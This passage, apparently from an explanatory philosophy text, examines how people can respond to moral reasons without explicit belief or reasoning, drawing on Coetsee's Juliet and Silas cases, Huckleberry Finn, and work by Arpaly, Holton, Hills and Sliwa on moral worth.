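# Appreciating moral reasons without explicit reasoning

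## What does it mean to appreciate a moral reason without thinking about it?

People often do the right thing for a good reason without first working out that the reason is good. A man who sees a child fall off her bicycle may pick her up before he thinks of duty or kindness, and few people would give him less credit for that. Philosophers ask what must be true of him for his act to count as a response to a moral reason rather than a lucky reflex. The question is harder for people who could not name the reason when asked, or who, like Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, sincerely believe that the right act is wrong. In *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons*, Marilie Coetsee (2020) considers five answers, rejects four, and defends the fifth, which requires a certain kind of felt experience. Her argument depends on a handful of terms, several of which other philosophers use differently.

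### Reasons, and acting for them

Philosophers, following T. M. Scanlon, describe a normative reason as a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. If a joke is funny but will embarrass somebody in the room, there is a reason to tell it and a reason to keep quiet, and both remain reasons even if one outweighs the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) contrasts normative reasons with motivating reasons, the considerations in light of which someone actually acts. Most philosophers take normative reasons to be facts, and on the usual understanding such a fact can bear on what a person should do before she has noticed it.

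A moral reason is a consideration, such as someone's pain, a promise or a danger to life, that counts morally for or against an act. This definition relies on the word "morally", and philosophers have not settled what, if anything, distinguishes moral reasons from other reasons. Clear examples like these are enough to start with.

A person can do what a reason supports without acting for that reason. Suppose a tax on sugary drinks would reduce obesity in children. That is a reason for a finance minister to introduce it. But a corrupt minister might introduce it because her husband owns a company that makes low-sugar drinks, in which case reducing obesity would play no part in why she did it.

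It is also not quite enough for the consideration that moves someone to be the right one. In an example from Julia Markovits, a philosopher who writes on moral worth, a man runs into a burning house and can truthfully say he did so because there is a child inside whom he can help escape. But he cares about this only because he expects praise and a reward. He acts for the right reason in one sense, but he is not responding to the child's danger as the moral reason it is. His act therefore lacks moral worth, the credit an agent earns for a right act because of why she did it. Some philosophers think he lacks a desire to save the child for the child's own sake. Others think he lacks a kind of knowledge, such as knowing that the consideration that moves him is a normative reason.

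### Juliet

In Coetsee's main example, which borrows its names from Shakespeare, Juliet's family is feuding with another family in a society that prizes machismo and status. She watches her cousin Tybalt punch Benvolio, who belongs to the other side, in the eye. She sees that Benvolio is badly injured and in great pain. This disturbs her, and she tries to coax Tybalt into stopping. He asks what is wrong with her and whether she cares about the family's honour. Juliet hardly knows what to answer. She tells him that she does care, and supposes that she is "just a softie who can't bear seeing people in pain".

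Juliet can easily say that Benvolio's pain is what moves her. But she lacks the concepts to describe it as something that counts morally against the beating, so she attributes her reaction to her temperament, which she finds slightly embarrassing. Coetsee asks her readers to grant that Juliet still appreciates Benvolio's pain as a moral reason for Tybalt to stop.

To appreciate a moral reason, in Coetsee's sense, is to represent a consideration as a moral reason in the way that matters for moral agency (being someone whose conduct is open to moral assessment). In ordinary English, people can appreciate a danger only if it exists. Coetsee calls appreciation "non-factive" because, in her sense, people can appreciate a consideration as a moral reason even if it isn't real or isn't a moral reason. If Benvolio were faking his pain, Juliet could still appreciate it as a moral reason. A slight to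 Tybalt's family might be real without being a moral reason to hit people, but the story doesn't rule out that he appreciates it as one.

So appreciation is not in itself an achievement. Coetsee assumes that a person deserves moral praise for an act only if the act can at least be traced to an earlier appreciation of moral reasons, but this still allows someone to appreciate moral reasons without deserving praise. That is useful because somebody who gets morality wrong is still a moral agent, whom others can blame or argue with, and an account of what makes her a moral agent should cover her mistakes too.

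A related debate makes the idea seem less peculiar. Many philosophers hold that anyone who acts for a reason must in some way take it to be a normative reason, so they have to explain what this "taking" is. The natural answer is that it is a belief. A rival answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reasons describes as quasi-perceptual, is that the consideration seems to the agent to be a reason, much as a stick in water seems bent whatever she believes about it. Coetsee's proposal is closer to the second answer. Animals and young children are among the difficult cases in this debate, because they arguably act for reasons without being able to think of what they do as good.

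### Three things "implicit" can mean

Coetsee calls Juliet's appreciation implicit, and the word covers at least three conditions that are easy to run together.

A person can appreciate a moral reason without deliberating about it. Markovits gives the case of Captain Sullenberger, who landed an Airbus that had lost all engine thrust and saved everyone on board. He said afterwards that he had not been thinking about the possible loss of life, and suggested that doing so would have distracted him. Yet he presumably believed throughout that those lives were a reason to land safely, and could have said so the next day.

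A person may appreciate a moral reason that she has not put, or cannot put, into words. A stroke, for example, can take away someone's speech without changing her moral convictions.

Lastly, the agent may not believe, under any moral description, that the consideration is a reason. As Coetsee presents her, Juliet believes that Benvolio is in pain but has no explicit belief that his pain is a moral reason. Implicit appreciation in the strict sense is appreciation without that belief. A theory that explains how Sullenberger can act well without deliberating may not explain Juliet's case.

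Someone might object that Juliet may firmly but tacitly believe that the pain is a moral reason, since the main evidence that she lacks this belief is that she lacks the words for it. Coetsee notices this issue, and suspects that Markovits and Nomy Arpaly, another philosopher of moral worth, assume that any belief must take a form the believer can reason with and spell out. But even if Juliet has a wordless belief, one still has to explain what makes it a belief about a moral reason and not just a strong reaction to a bloodied eye.

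### Caring about a reason, and caring about it as a reason

Two sentences about Juliet bring out the distinction on which the debate turns:

- Benvolio's pain is in fact a moral reason, and Juliet is concerned about it.
- Juliet is concerned about Benvolio's pain as a moral reason.

The sentence about what the pain in fact is describes her concern *de re*, Latin for "of the thing". The sentence with "as a moral reason" describes it *de dicto*, roughly "of what is said". The *de re* sentence can be true when the *de dicto* one is false. Michael Nelson gives an everyday example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*. Sally sees a man laughing across a room and thinks that he is happy. The man is her brother, but she hasn't recognised him. Her belief is about her brother, but it would be misleading to report that Sally believes her brother is happy.

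Nelson separates three versions of the distinction, and the most helpful one here concerns swapping descriptions. The *de re* sentence stays true if we swap in any other true description of the pain. If the pain is also the talk of Verona, then Juliet is concerned about the talk of Verona, whether or not she has heard the gossip. Such a swap can make the *de dicto* sentence false, because that sentence describes how she thinks of the pain.

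The terms *de dicto* and *de re* have slightly different meanings in a related debate about motives. As Lerm explains in *What is moral fetishism?* (2024), the *de dicto* account of moral worth, which goes back to Kant, holds that an act is praiseworthy when the agent does it because it is right. On the *de re* account, the act is praiseworthy when she does it for the features that make it right. Michael Smith called the Kantian motive a fetish, but Bosco disputes this in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?* (2025). Coetsee uses *de dicto* to describe how an agent represents a consideration, not whether she has a general desire to do right. Juliet could therefore see the pain as a moral reason and still act wholly out of concern for Benvolio, without thinking about being good.

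### Representing and feeling

A mental representation is a mental item that is about something. The belief that it is raining and the sight of a wet street are examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* defines it as a mental object with semantic properties, such as referring to a thing or being true under certain conditions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the term "content" for what a mental representation represents.

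A creature can represent a thing without representing it as the thing it is. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, gives the example of an animal that has no concept of a square but may still see one, and so be conscious of it, without representing it as a square. The example makes it harder to credit Juliet with more than a *de re* concern, because she does not seem to have the concept of a moral reason, or at least not in a form she could explain. Perhaps she likewise represents the pain, which is a moral reason, without representing it as one. Anyone who disagrees must explain how she can represent it *as* a moral reason without a concept she could spell out. Four of the five accounts are attempts to explain what it is to represent a moral reason as such.

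The same article by Block mainly distinguishes two things that people call consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, meaning that there is something it is like, from the inside, to be in the state. Block admits that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to examples. The obvious ones are seeing, hearing and being in pain, and he also includes thoughts, desires and emotions. A state is access-conscious when its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Block does not require speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

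The two usually occur together, so it takes unusual cases to separate them. People with damage to the primary visual cortex sometimes have "blindsight". They report seeing nothing in part of the visual field, but when an experimenter makes them guess between, say, a vertical and a horizontal line, some guess reliably. Block imagines a patient who has learned to prompt himself. This patient simply knows that there is a line in front of him, and can reason with and act on that knowledge, but there is nothing it is like for him to see the line. Block knows of no such patient and claims only that the description makes sense. His example of the reverse case is a pneumatic drill outside the window during an intense conversation. You experience the noise all morning, and at noon you suddenly realise that it has been going on for some time. Only then can you think or complain about it.

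Block also holds that phenomenal properties are distinct from any property defined by a state's role in thought and behaviour. He rightly calls this the controversial part of his view. If it is false, two people may never differ only in how things feel to them.

### Silas, and two tests

Silas, another cousin of Juliet's, sees the same punch, realises that Benvolio is in great pain, and, like Juliet, tries to get Tybalt to stop. But Coetsee makes him a psychopath in the sense of what she calls "philosophical folklore", someone who is constitutionally unable to perceive moral considerations as moral and is numb to their force. She distinguishes this invented figure sharply from any psychiatric diagnosis, and Silas is not evidence of what people with clinical psychopathy understand. Coetsee varies his psychology to suit the account under discussion, but in every version he is blind to moral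 reasons and does what they support only by luck.

We can use the cousins to test any account of implicit appreciation. The account is too strict if it excludes Juliet and too loose if it includes Silas.

Both tests rest on judgments about imaginary people. Coetsee stipulates that Silas is blind to moral reasons, so she cannot be mistaken about that, but she can be mistaken in thinking that a person so described could also meet the condition a given account sets. A defender of the account may therefore reply that Silas, properly described, does not meet the condition. Or the defender may accept that he meets it and conclude that he was never blind to moral reasons.

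Coetsee states the four accounts she rejects as necessary and sufficient conditions. Her own account gives only a necessary condition, and only for basic cases, because she allows that an agent who has had the experience once may later represent the same kind of reason without having the experience again.

| Account | An agent implicitly appreciates a consideration as a moral reason… |
|---|---|
| *De re* | if and only if it is a moral reason and her concern about it for its own sake leads her to want the act done |
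| Discursive | if and only if her representation of it supports the inferences typical of moral reasons, and she can state them, at least with some prompting |
| Causal-tracking | if and only if she represents it by a type of state that reliably varies with moral reasons |
| Functional-role | if and only if her representation of it has the causes and effects typical of representing moral reasons |
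| Phenomenal | only if, at least in basic cases, her representation of it comes with a particular felt experience |

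## Is it enough to care about the right things, as Huckleberry Finn does?

On the *de re* account, an agent need only care about the right thing. She need not think of it as a moral reason, and may even believe she is acting wrongly. Philosophers who find this view attractive usually have Huckleberry Finn in mind, so it helps to know what Huck does in the novel and what he tells himself about it.

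### Huck and Jim

In chapter 16 of Twain's 1884 novel (reprinted by Project Gutenberg in *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn, Chapters 16 to 20*, 2004), Huck has run away from an abusive home and is drifting down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from his owner, Miss Watson. They are looking for the town of Cairo, where Jim expects to be free. The more excited Jim gets, the worse Huck feels. Huck thinks that Miss Watson taught him his lessons and manners and tried to be good to him, and that he is letting her property go. Then Jim says that he will save up to buy his wife, and that if the man who owns their two children won't sell them, he will get an abolitionist to steal them. Huck is appalled, because the children belong to a man who "hadn't ever done me no harm". He decides to paddle ashore and report Jim, and at once feels "light as a feather".

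As Huck pushes off, Jim calls out that Huck is the best friend he has ever had, and the only white gentleman who ever kept a promise to him. Huck feels sick, but tells himself he has to turn Jim in. Two men with guns come along in a skiff, looking for runaways, and ask whether the man on the raft is white or black. Huck tries to answer but can't get the words out. Then he says, "He's white." He leads the men to conclude that there is smallpox aboard by begging them to help him with his sick father. They keep their distance, and each floats him a twenty-dollar gold piece. Afterwards Huck is sure he has done wrong. But he reckons he would feel just as bad if he had given Jim up, so he resolves in future to do "whichever come handiest at the time".

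The second crisis comes in chapter 31 (*Adventures of Huckleberry Finn, Chapters 31 to 35*, 2004), after a swindler travelling with them sells Jim for forty dollars. Huck considers writing home, worries about the shame if people hear what he has done, and then becomes frightened that Providence has been watching him all along. His sense of a higher authority is entirely on the side of turning Jim in. He tries to pray but can't, because he knows he doesn't mean it. So he writes to Miss Watson to tell her where Jim is, and feels clean of sin for the first time in his life. Before praying, he puts the letter down and thinks about the journey. He remembers Jim standing Huck's watch on top of his own so that Huck could sleep, and how glad Jim was when Huck came back out of the fog. He picks up the letter, trembling, tells himself, "All right, then, I'll *go* to hell", and tears it up. He plans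 to steal Jim out of slavery again, which he regards as going back to wickedness.

In chapter 16 Huck fails to carry out a decision, whereas in chapter 31 he makes one after a good deal of thought. But he is thinking about Jim, and he never asks himself in either chapter whether slavery is right.

### Sympathy against a bad morality

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, introduced Huck into philosophy as an example of sympathy in conflict with a bad morality. He defined a bad morality as "a morality whose principles I deeply disapprove of", and used "sympathy" for every sort of fellow-feeling, such as pity for someone's loneliness or reluctance to bring misfortune on him. Such a feeling may lead a person to help, or even to think that she ought to help, but Bennett held that it is not itself a judgment about what she ought to do. Sympathy wins in Huck's case, but that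 does not make it a better guide in general. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), a reply to the article, highlights Bennett's view that sympathy can also conflict with a good morality, and that its victory, even when welcome, is a victory of irrationality over reason.

The conflict in the novel is less clear-cut than this. Huck's conscience moves him partly through sympathy for kind Miss Watson and for the stranger who owns Jim's two children and could lose them. And Jim shouts across the water about friendship and a promise, which do more than invite pity.

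Bennett's historical example is also flawed. He wanted a real person who separated sympathy from moral judgment, and chose Heinrich Himmler, who, he thought, still had human sympathies but acted against them and suffered stomach pains as a result. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, went back to the 1943 speech on which Bennett relied. Earlier in that speech Himmler confined decency and loyalty to "those of our own blood", and there is no evidence that he felt any sympathy for the people he murdered. He was also discussing his stomach pains with his fiancée as early as 1928. Holton doubts that anyone can separate sympathy from moral judgment as cleanly as Bennett supposed. One failed example doesn't show that this is impossible, but it leaves Bennett's division with little support beyond his definition.

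### Doing right against one's own judgment

In *Moral Worth*, a 2002 article, Arpaly says that on Bennett's reading, Huck acts on fellow-feeling alone and is a racist boy who happened to do something good. She thinks he deserves more credit. Akrasia is the Greek term for acting against one's own best judgment, and the usual examples are lapses. Arpaly calls Huck's case "inverse akrasia" because his judgment is mistaken and he does the right thing by acting against it.

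Inverse akrasia doesn't earn anyone credit by itself. Arpaly borrows Donald Davidson's example of a man who decides not to brush his teeth and then brushes them anyway. If people ought to brush their teeth every night, he has done what he should, but nobody would admire him for it. Huck is different because of what moves him. Jim shares his language, his superstitions and his ignorance, and as they travel together Huck keeps noticing, without deliberating, that Jim is a person much like himself. At one point he finds himself apologising to Jim, which his society would have thought unimaginable. On Arpaly's reading, this perception is a large part of why he can't turn Jim in. She doesn't think he has the right moral belief "anywhere in his head".

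Arpaly holds that a person deserves praise for a right act if she does it for the reasons that make it right, and deserves more praise the deeper her concern for those reasons. Wanting to act rightly is neither necessary nor sufficient for deserving praise. To show that it is not sufficient, Arpaly imagines Ron, an extremist who believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. He would very much like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but refrains because he wants to do the right thing. Tamara's being Jewish is not what makes it wrong to kill her, so it is only by luck that Ron's principles lead him to act rightly. The case of Joseph Goebbels shows why depth of concern matters. He had fits of compassion for the victims of the Nazis, but he regarded these fits as weakness of will and got over them easily. Suppose that one evening he was tired, gave in to his compassion, and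 let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Arpaly thinks he would deserve almost no praise, even if he acted for the same reason as Huck, because his concern was so shallow.

It is unclear, though, whether Huck responds to Jim's personhood. If he saw Jim as fully a person, he might be expected to see some force in a father's wish to have his own children, but he thinks the wish lowers Jim. In chapter 31, he changes his mind because he remembers how Jim treated *him*, which looks more like friendship and gratitude. Arpaly can accept this, since friendship and gratitude can be moral reasons too, but it would make Huck's moral vision narrower than she suggests.

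Julia Markovits defends a closely related view in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010). She argues that an agent earns credit when she acts for the reasons that make the act right, whether or not she believes that it is right. In a passage that Holton quotes, she adds that her point does not depend on the correct interpretation of Huck, since it is enough that we can imagine someone who acts rightly while sincerely believing that he acts wrongly.

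Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus (1991) approached the question through the study of skill. As Coetsee reports their view, exemplary moral agents respond directly and spontaneously to the features of a situation that give them moral reasons, without representing those features to themselves as reasons. This is plausible for someone who has become very good at dealing with people, but Huck is a harder case. An expert may not need her moral beliefs while she acts, whereas Huck's moral beliefs conflict with what he does, so someone could give the expert full credit and still hesitate to give it to Huck.

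### What Huck believes

Holton denies that Huck is akratic. He uses the term "moral blindsight", by analogy with blindsight, for acting on a moral reason while quite unaware of doing so. Arpaly's version of Huck has moral blindsight, but Holton argues that the Huck Twain wrote does not.

Holton's best evidence comes from Twain's revisions of the chapter 16 episode for a reading tour that began in 1895. Twain introduced the episode as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". In the reading copy, after Jim calls out from the raft, Huck says that he couldn't tell "whether I was doing right or doing wrong", and that he just gave up. If so, he has no settled judgment to act against when he lies to the two men. In a version for the South African leg of the tour, Huck tells his conscience that it doesn't know right from wrong, since it would have kept him awake for a week whether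 he had protected Jim or betrayed him. Holton infers that Huck's conscience could torment him over betraying Jim only if some part of him already recognised loyalty to Jim as a moral matter.

However, the revisions date from about ten years after the novel, and in the published chapter Huck returns to the raft saying that he "knowed very well" he had done wrong. Holton suggests that "wrong" here may mean only what Huck's conscience calls wrong. He thinks chapter 31 should be read in much the same way, but this reading is more awkward there because Huck expects to go to hell for his choice, which is hard to read as a report of somebody else's opinion.

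Apart from Twain, Holton has general reasons for thinking that moral blindsight is rare. People like to think well of themselves, so someone moved by moral reasons will usually notice them and want the credit. Sympathy also tends to produce moral belief, somewhat as seeing a thing makes us believe it is there. But he defends the possibility of moral blindsight against Zoë Johnson King, who argues that someone who has no idea she is performing a certain type of act performs it by accident. Cyclists are a counterexample. To turn, a rider briefly steers the opposite way, and most riders have no idea that they do this, though they do it reliably and had to learn it. Holton grants that Huck isn't much like the cyclist, because the steering is over too quickly to notice, while Huck notices exactly what he is doing for Jim. Still, the example shows that an act isn't accidental just because the person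 is unaware of doing it.

On Arpaly's account, Huck thinks that people should be loyal to their friends, but that Miss Watson's property rights outweigh this. So he believes that his friendship with Jim is a moral reason to help him, but not that helping him is right on balance. Inverse akrasia concerns the belief about what is right on balance, while implicit appreciation, in the strict sense, concerns beliefs about individual reasons. Huck may appreciate Jim's personhood as a reason without believing that it is one, but this probably isn't true of their friendship. Juliet, who has no explicit belief about the moral standing of Benvolio's pain, is a clearer example of implicit appreciation than Huck.

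Matilde Liberti, whose work Holton discusses, explains Huck's conduct without appealing to weakness. Liberti argues that Huck is morally incapable of betraying Jim. He can't do it because of who he is, rather than because of a physical incapacity like a paralysed arm, and Liberti traces his conduct to an underlying moral identity. The text gives this reading some support, since Huck can't find the words either in front of the armed men or on his knees. Holton replies that one can easily imagine Huck betraying Jim. In chapter 31 he very nearly does, since he writes the letter and is happy about it until he starts remembering.

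Some readers think much less of Huck, mainly because at the end of the novel he goes along with Tom Sawyer's callous and unnecessary manipulation of Jim, which Tom carries on for his own glory. According to Holton, Kristina Gehrman (2018) and Steve Clarke (2020) both give the final chapters great weight and see Huck as deeply flawed. Holton says he doesn't know what to make of these chapters. He notes that literary critics tend to read them as an allegory of the Reconstruction era, and he mostly follows Hemingway's advice to stop reading before they begin.

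That is convenient, but it passes over a difficulty. On the river Huck resolved to do whatever comes handiest, which leaves him poorly placed to resist Tom's schemes. He has never reached a conclusion about how people may treat Jim that he could use to object to them. Arpaly accepts part of this. She says that Huck would be a better person if his convictions were not so appalling, and that some right acts, such as voting for the right candidate, are very hard for people who can't deliberate well. But if people deserve praise for particular acts, as she holds, Huck still deserves it for what he did for Jim on the river, despite his later failure.

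### Caring about rightness itself

If caring about Jim is enough for moral worth, is caring about doing right also enough? Michael Smith criticizes that motive as fetishistic. Coetsee explains that philosophers who take moral judgments to be beliefs have to say why these beliefs so often move people to act. The belief that my car won't run moves me to take it to a mechanic because I want to drive it. Similarly, the belief that I have a moral reason to help someone may move me because I have a standing desire to do whatever is moral. Smith objects that this misdescribes good people. On this account, Juliet would want to help Benvolio only because helping him is right, so her concern for him would derive from a more abstract concern with morality.

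Arpaly illustrates the charge with Flaubert's Emma Bovary, who falls ill after an affair ends badly, then sews clothes for the poor and feeds tramps in her kitchen, but loses interest in orphans when the next lover appears. She seems to love the romance of morality. But Emma's trouble is partly that her interest is so shallow, and a person could care about rightness deeply. Such a person could also care about Benvolio for his own sake. Her concern for him would then not be derivative, and Smith's objection would not apply to her. It applies to someone who would have no interest in Benvolio if morality didn't require it. Ron's case raises the more serious worry about a concern for rightness, because it shows that this concern attaches to whatever a person happens to believe is right.

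In a later paper, *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, Arpaly argues that wanting to do what is right and caring about the things that make acts right can't both confer moral worth. She imagines two people who consistently act well, Diana de Dicto from the first motive and Deirdre de Rey from the second. A clever teacher then convinces them both that morality requires something they have always rightly refused to do. Diana starts doing it, but Deirdre says that if refusing is wrong, she doesn't want to be right.

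1. If a motive gives right acts moral worth, it never leads to blameworthy acts, leaving aside self-deception, mixed motives and the like.
2. The desire to do right sometimes leads to wrong acts, when people honestly but mistakenly believe that they are acting rightly.
3. So if the desire to do right gives acts moral worth, an honest belief that one's act is right excuses one from blame.
4. If believing an act right excuses a person from blame, believing an act wrong disqualifies a person from esteem.
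5. Huck believes that his act is wrong. So if the desire to do right gives acts moral worth, Huck deserves no esteem.
6. If concern for what makes acts right gives them moral worth, Huck does deserve esteem.
7. Therefore the two motives cannot both give acts moral worth.

Arpaly expects step 4 to meet the most resistance, and supports it by comparing moral ignorance with ignorance of fact. Eve is not to blame if she gives Sasha poison that she sincerely believes is vitamins. Nor does she deserve esteem for giving him vitamins she believes are poison, even if she isn't trying to kill him and only enjoys watching him swallow purple pills.

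The vitamin case may not prove enough. Eve has no good motive in it, and it is hard to see how she could, since nobody can sensibly give Sasha a pill for his health while believing that it will kill him. Huck, however, can help Jim for Jim's sake while believing that he is doing wrong. So a philosopher who wants both motives to count could say that Eve loses our esteem because her false belief leaves no room for a good motive, while Huck's false belief leaves his motive intact. Arpaly insists that if moral ignorance excuses, it must do so in the same way as factual ignorance. Her opponent can agree, and claim that what matters in both cases is the belief's effect on the motive.

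Those who think only the desire to do right confers moral worth have to deny Huck esteem, but they need not blame him. Arpaly observes that almost all philosophers hold that a person can be blameworthy only for a wrong act, though Michael Zimmerman is an exception and does blame Huck. Kant allowed that some motives deserve praise and encouragement without deserving esteem, and a Kantian could say this of Huck's attachment to Jim. This verdict is humane and consistent, but it gives Huck no more esteem than Kant's grocer, who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business, even though Huck's reason for acting has far more to do with what makes his act right than the grocer's does.

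### Purple balloons

Even if Arpaly is right about whom to praise, we can still ask whether caring about what is in fact a moral reason amounts to appreciating it *as* one. Coetsee constructs the *de re* account to test this. Its two conditions are that the consideration really is a moral reason, and that the agent's concern about it for its own sake makes her want the act done.

The phrase "for its own sake" excludes people like the man who runs into the burning house for the reward. Coetsee draws the account from Arpaly and from Dreyfus and Dreyfus, but Arpaly was asking which right acts deserve praise, not what it is to represent something as a moral reason. Coetsee allows appreciation to be mistaken, whereas the account's first condition rules mistakes out. Ron treats Tamara's being Jewish as a moral reason to spare her, so in Coetsee's sense he may well appreciate it as one, though wrongly.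 An account of appreciation should be able to include Ron, even though an account of praise should exclude him. The *de re* account therefore fails on Coetsee's own definition, even without the case of Silas, but this does not count against Arpaly's view of moral worth.

Silas's case challenges the second condition. In this version of the story, he has a fetish about pain, quite different from the fetish Smith complained of, that makes him want pain to stop. Coetsee compares him to someone who becomes preoccupied with purple balloons and wants to pop every one they see. Benvolio's pain is a moral reason to stop Tybalt, and Silas is concerned about that pain for its own sake and wants Tybalt to stop. So he meets both conditions, as Juliet does. But the badness of pain plays no part in how he sees it, and Coetsee concludes that his concern is of the wrong sort.

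Arpaly's defenders can question whether he has the concern at all. Arpaly takes concern to be a form of desire. In the 2002 article she declines to choose a theory of desire, though she and Timothy Schroeder later developed one. She instead offers three "modestly reliable" signs of how much someone cares: what the person feels, what she notices, and how much it takes to stop her acting. Someone who cared about Benvolio's pain would see him wince before other people did, be angry with Tybalt, and dread the next fight. She would probably want to know whether Benvolio would keep his sight, and whether anyone had gone to fetch his family. We don't expect anything like this from a person who pops balloons.

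If Silas only wants the pain gone, he would also be satisfied if a blow knocked Benvolio unconscious or killed him. Either would horrify Juliet. This suggests that Silas isn't concerned about what makes it right to stop Tybalt, which is the harm to Benvolio and not simply the presence of pain. Arpaly allows for someone like Silas. She says that if Huck had helped Jim because of some primitive mechanism, like the human weakness for animals with big eyes, he wouldn't have been acting for reasons at all.

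I think this is a good answer to Silas as Coetsee first describes him, but she can describe him differently. His preoccupation might be with people's welfare as a whole, so that killing Benvolio would be no solution. Coetsee suggests in a footnote that it could even be with whatever we ought to pursue according to the correct moral theory, such as the greatest happiness. We could also give him the sharp eyes, the dread and the persistence. But the more of this we add, the less obvious it is that he is blind to anything. Most of us would call a man caring if he spent years looking out for other people's distress, grieved over it, and went to trouble for them without wanting anything in return. Anyone who insists that his preoccupation is still only a fetish would have to say what is missing.

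Coetsee answers that Silas doesn't see the pain as bad in the way that matters for moral reasons. But people can care well even with very confused ideas of what is morally bad, as Arpaly illustrates with a man called Ted. Ted says that he may not be a moral guy, because he drinks, gambles and doesn't mind that his brother is gay. He wants people not to be miserable and his friends to be happy. When his friend Clarissa is having a crisis, he sees that talking about it over a drink would help her, and he buys her one although he believes that drinking is immoral. It would be absurd to class Ted with Silas.

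The *de re* account doesn't distinguish Ted from Silas, because both men meet its conditions. Arpaly's three signs don't distinguish them either, since she treats the signs as evidence of concern and not as what concern consists in. She points out that a man can care about morality while fast asleep. A defender of the account therefore has to explain what caring is, in a way that includes Ted and excludes Silas. The defender could say that caring about Clarissa involves taking her misery to count in favour of helping her. That seems right, but it means that Ted represents her misery as a reason, which the account was meant to do without. The defender then has to explain how Ted does this when his explicit beliefs about morality help him so little.

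## Must an agent be able to say what the reason is?

Ted sees that Clarissa is miserable and buys her a drink. Anyone who gives him credit for this has to explain how he takes her misery to be a reason. On one answer, the discursive account, a person appreciates a consideration as a moral reason if she can do with it what people do with reasons, which is draw conclusions from them and state them when asked. She doesn't have to be thinking about it at the time.

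### Dez

Coetsee illustrates the idea with a teacher called Dez. A student asks Dez for extra credit, and at first she doesn't want to give it. Then she remembers that she recently let another student in the same class do extra credit. Both students are failing, and both have asked for the same thing. Because the cases are alike, fairness is relevant, and Dez infers that she has a moral reason to say yes.

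She reaches that conclusion because she knows when fairness applies and what follows when it does. Philosophers call an account of concepts inferentialist if it explains having a concept in terms of inferences like these. On the discursive account, these inferences are steps like the one from "these students are in the same position" to "I owe them the same treatment", and the agent must be able to put them into words, at least with some Socratic questioning.

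Dez spells everything out to herself, so she is not yet a case of implicit appreciation. But suppose that after another ten years of teaching, she reads a student's email and simply sees that she should say yes. Coetsee points out that her old inferences may still be shaping how she sorts the information. This could happen through what philosophers of mind call cognitive penetration, where what a person already knows or believes influences how things look to her. The evidence would be that Dez can still explain herself when asked, and that she isn't confabulating, or sincerely making up a story after the event.

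That last condition matters because a teacher who gives way to whichever student looks most upset might also talk about fairness afterwards, and believe it. But that teacher and Dez would decide other cases differently. If fairness guides Dez, her decision should depend on whether the second student is really failing, and much less on tears. Her explanation is good evidence of what guided her if her decisions vary in the way it implies, and the same goes for the reasons that language models give for their answers.

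In what Coetsee calls "articulate skilled agency", a person doesn't have to reason before she acts, but she can answer the questions that Elizabeth Anscombe made central to the philosophy of action: what are you doing, and why? Coetsee cites Julia Annas, who compares virtues to practical skills, and Peter Railton, who argues that people can learn to be attuned to moral reasons. An experienced electrician may spot a badly wired socket at a glance and then tell her apprentice what is wrong with it. Captain Sullenberger is another example. So the fact that good people often act without thinking is no objection to the discursive account.

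Juliet and Huck are different. Juliet has no history of reasoning from pain to duty that could have become habit. Calling herself a softie might explain her behaviour, but it gives Tybalt no reason to stop. Coetsee says Huck has no inferential grasp of an idea like free and equal moral agency, so he can't appeal to it even afterwards. The inferences he does make about Jim are often mistaken, as when he thinks less of Jim for wanting his own children.

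The phrase about Socratic prodding lets a defender include people who can state the reason only after being questioned. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an uneducated slave boy a series of questions until the boy sees how to double the area of a square, and readers still argue about how much of the answer was in the boy to begin with. A patient friend might ask Juliet whether she would want Tybalt to stop even if she didn't have to watch, and whether it would be all right for somebody to do the same to her. Juliet might end up saying that nobody should treat a person like that, but it would be unclear whether she had appreciated the reason all along or learned it from her friend. If the friend may ask as many leading questions as she likes, people who learn the reason during the conversation will pass the test. Restricting her to questions that bring out what Juliet already appreciated would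 require some other way of telling what that was. Coetsee avoids the problem by stipulating that Juliet lacks the concepts, so the strength of the example depends on that stipulation.

### Understanding and explaining

Juliet can say that Benvolio is in pain. Most people could add that his pain is a reason for Tybalt to stop. Far fewer could explain why pain gives anyone a reason to do anything. Someone who insists that moral agents must be able to say what their reasons are could mean any of these three abilities.

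Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, describes a demanding standard, though for understanding why an act is right or wrong, not for appreciating a reason. In one of her examples, Mary, who has thought a lot about vegetarianism, tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Eleanor believes her. Hills grants that Eleanor now knows why eating meat is wrong, but Eleanor couldn't say whether the same goes for fish, or for animals reared in better conditions. Mary understands why it is wrong because, in the right circumstances, she can do six things:

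1. follow somebody else's explanation of why eating meat is wrong;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude that eating meat is wrong from the fact that the farming is cruel;
4. draw the right conclusion about a similar practice from similar facts;
5. give the cruelty as the explanation, starting from the fact that eating meat is wrong;
6. find the right explanation for why a similar practice is wrong.

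This is close to the discursive account, and Hills links it to moral worth. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right does the right thing, but on her view his act has no moral worth, because he doesn't grasp the reasons that make it right. If grasping those reasons takes all six abilities, then Juliet's act has no moral worth either, which seems harsh, because nobody told her what to do and Benvolio's pain is what moved her.

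Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, accuses Hills of confusing moral understanding with the ability to articulate it. Her example is Julie, who is honest, caring and kind. In any situation, Julie does the right thing because it strikes her as right, and it strikes her as right because she is responding to the features that matter. But she isn't good at abstract cases, and if pressed to explain, she may shrug and say that it's just the right thing to do. Sliwa thinks Julie still has deep moral understanding.

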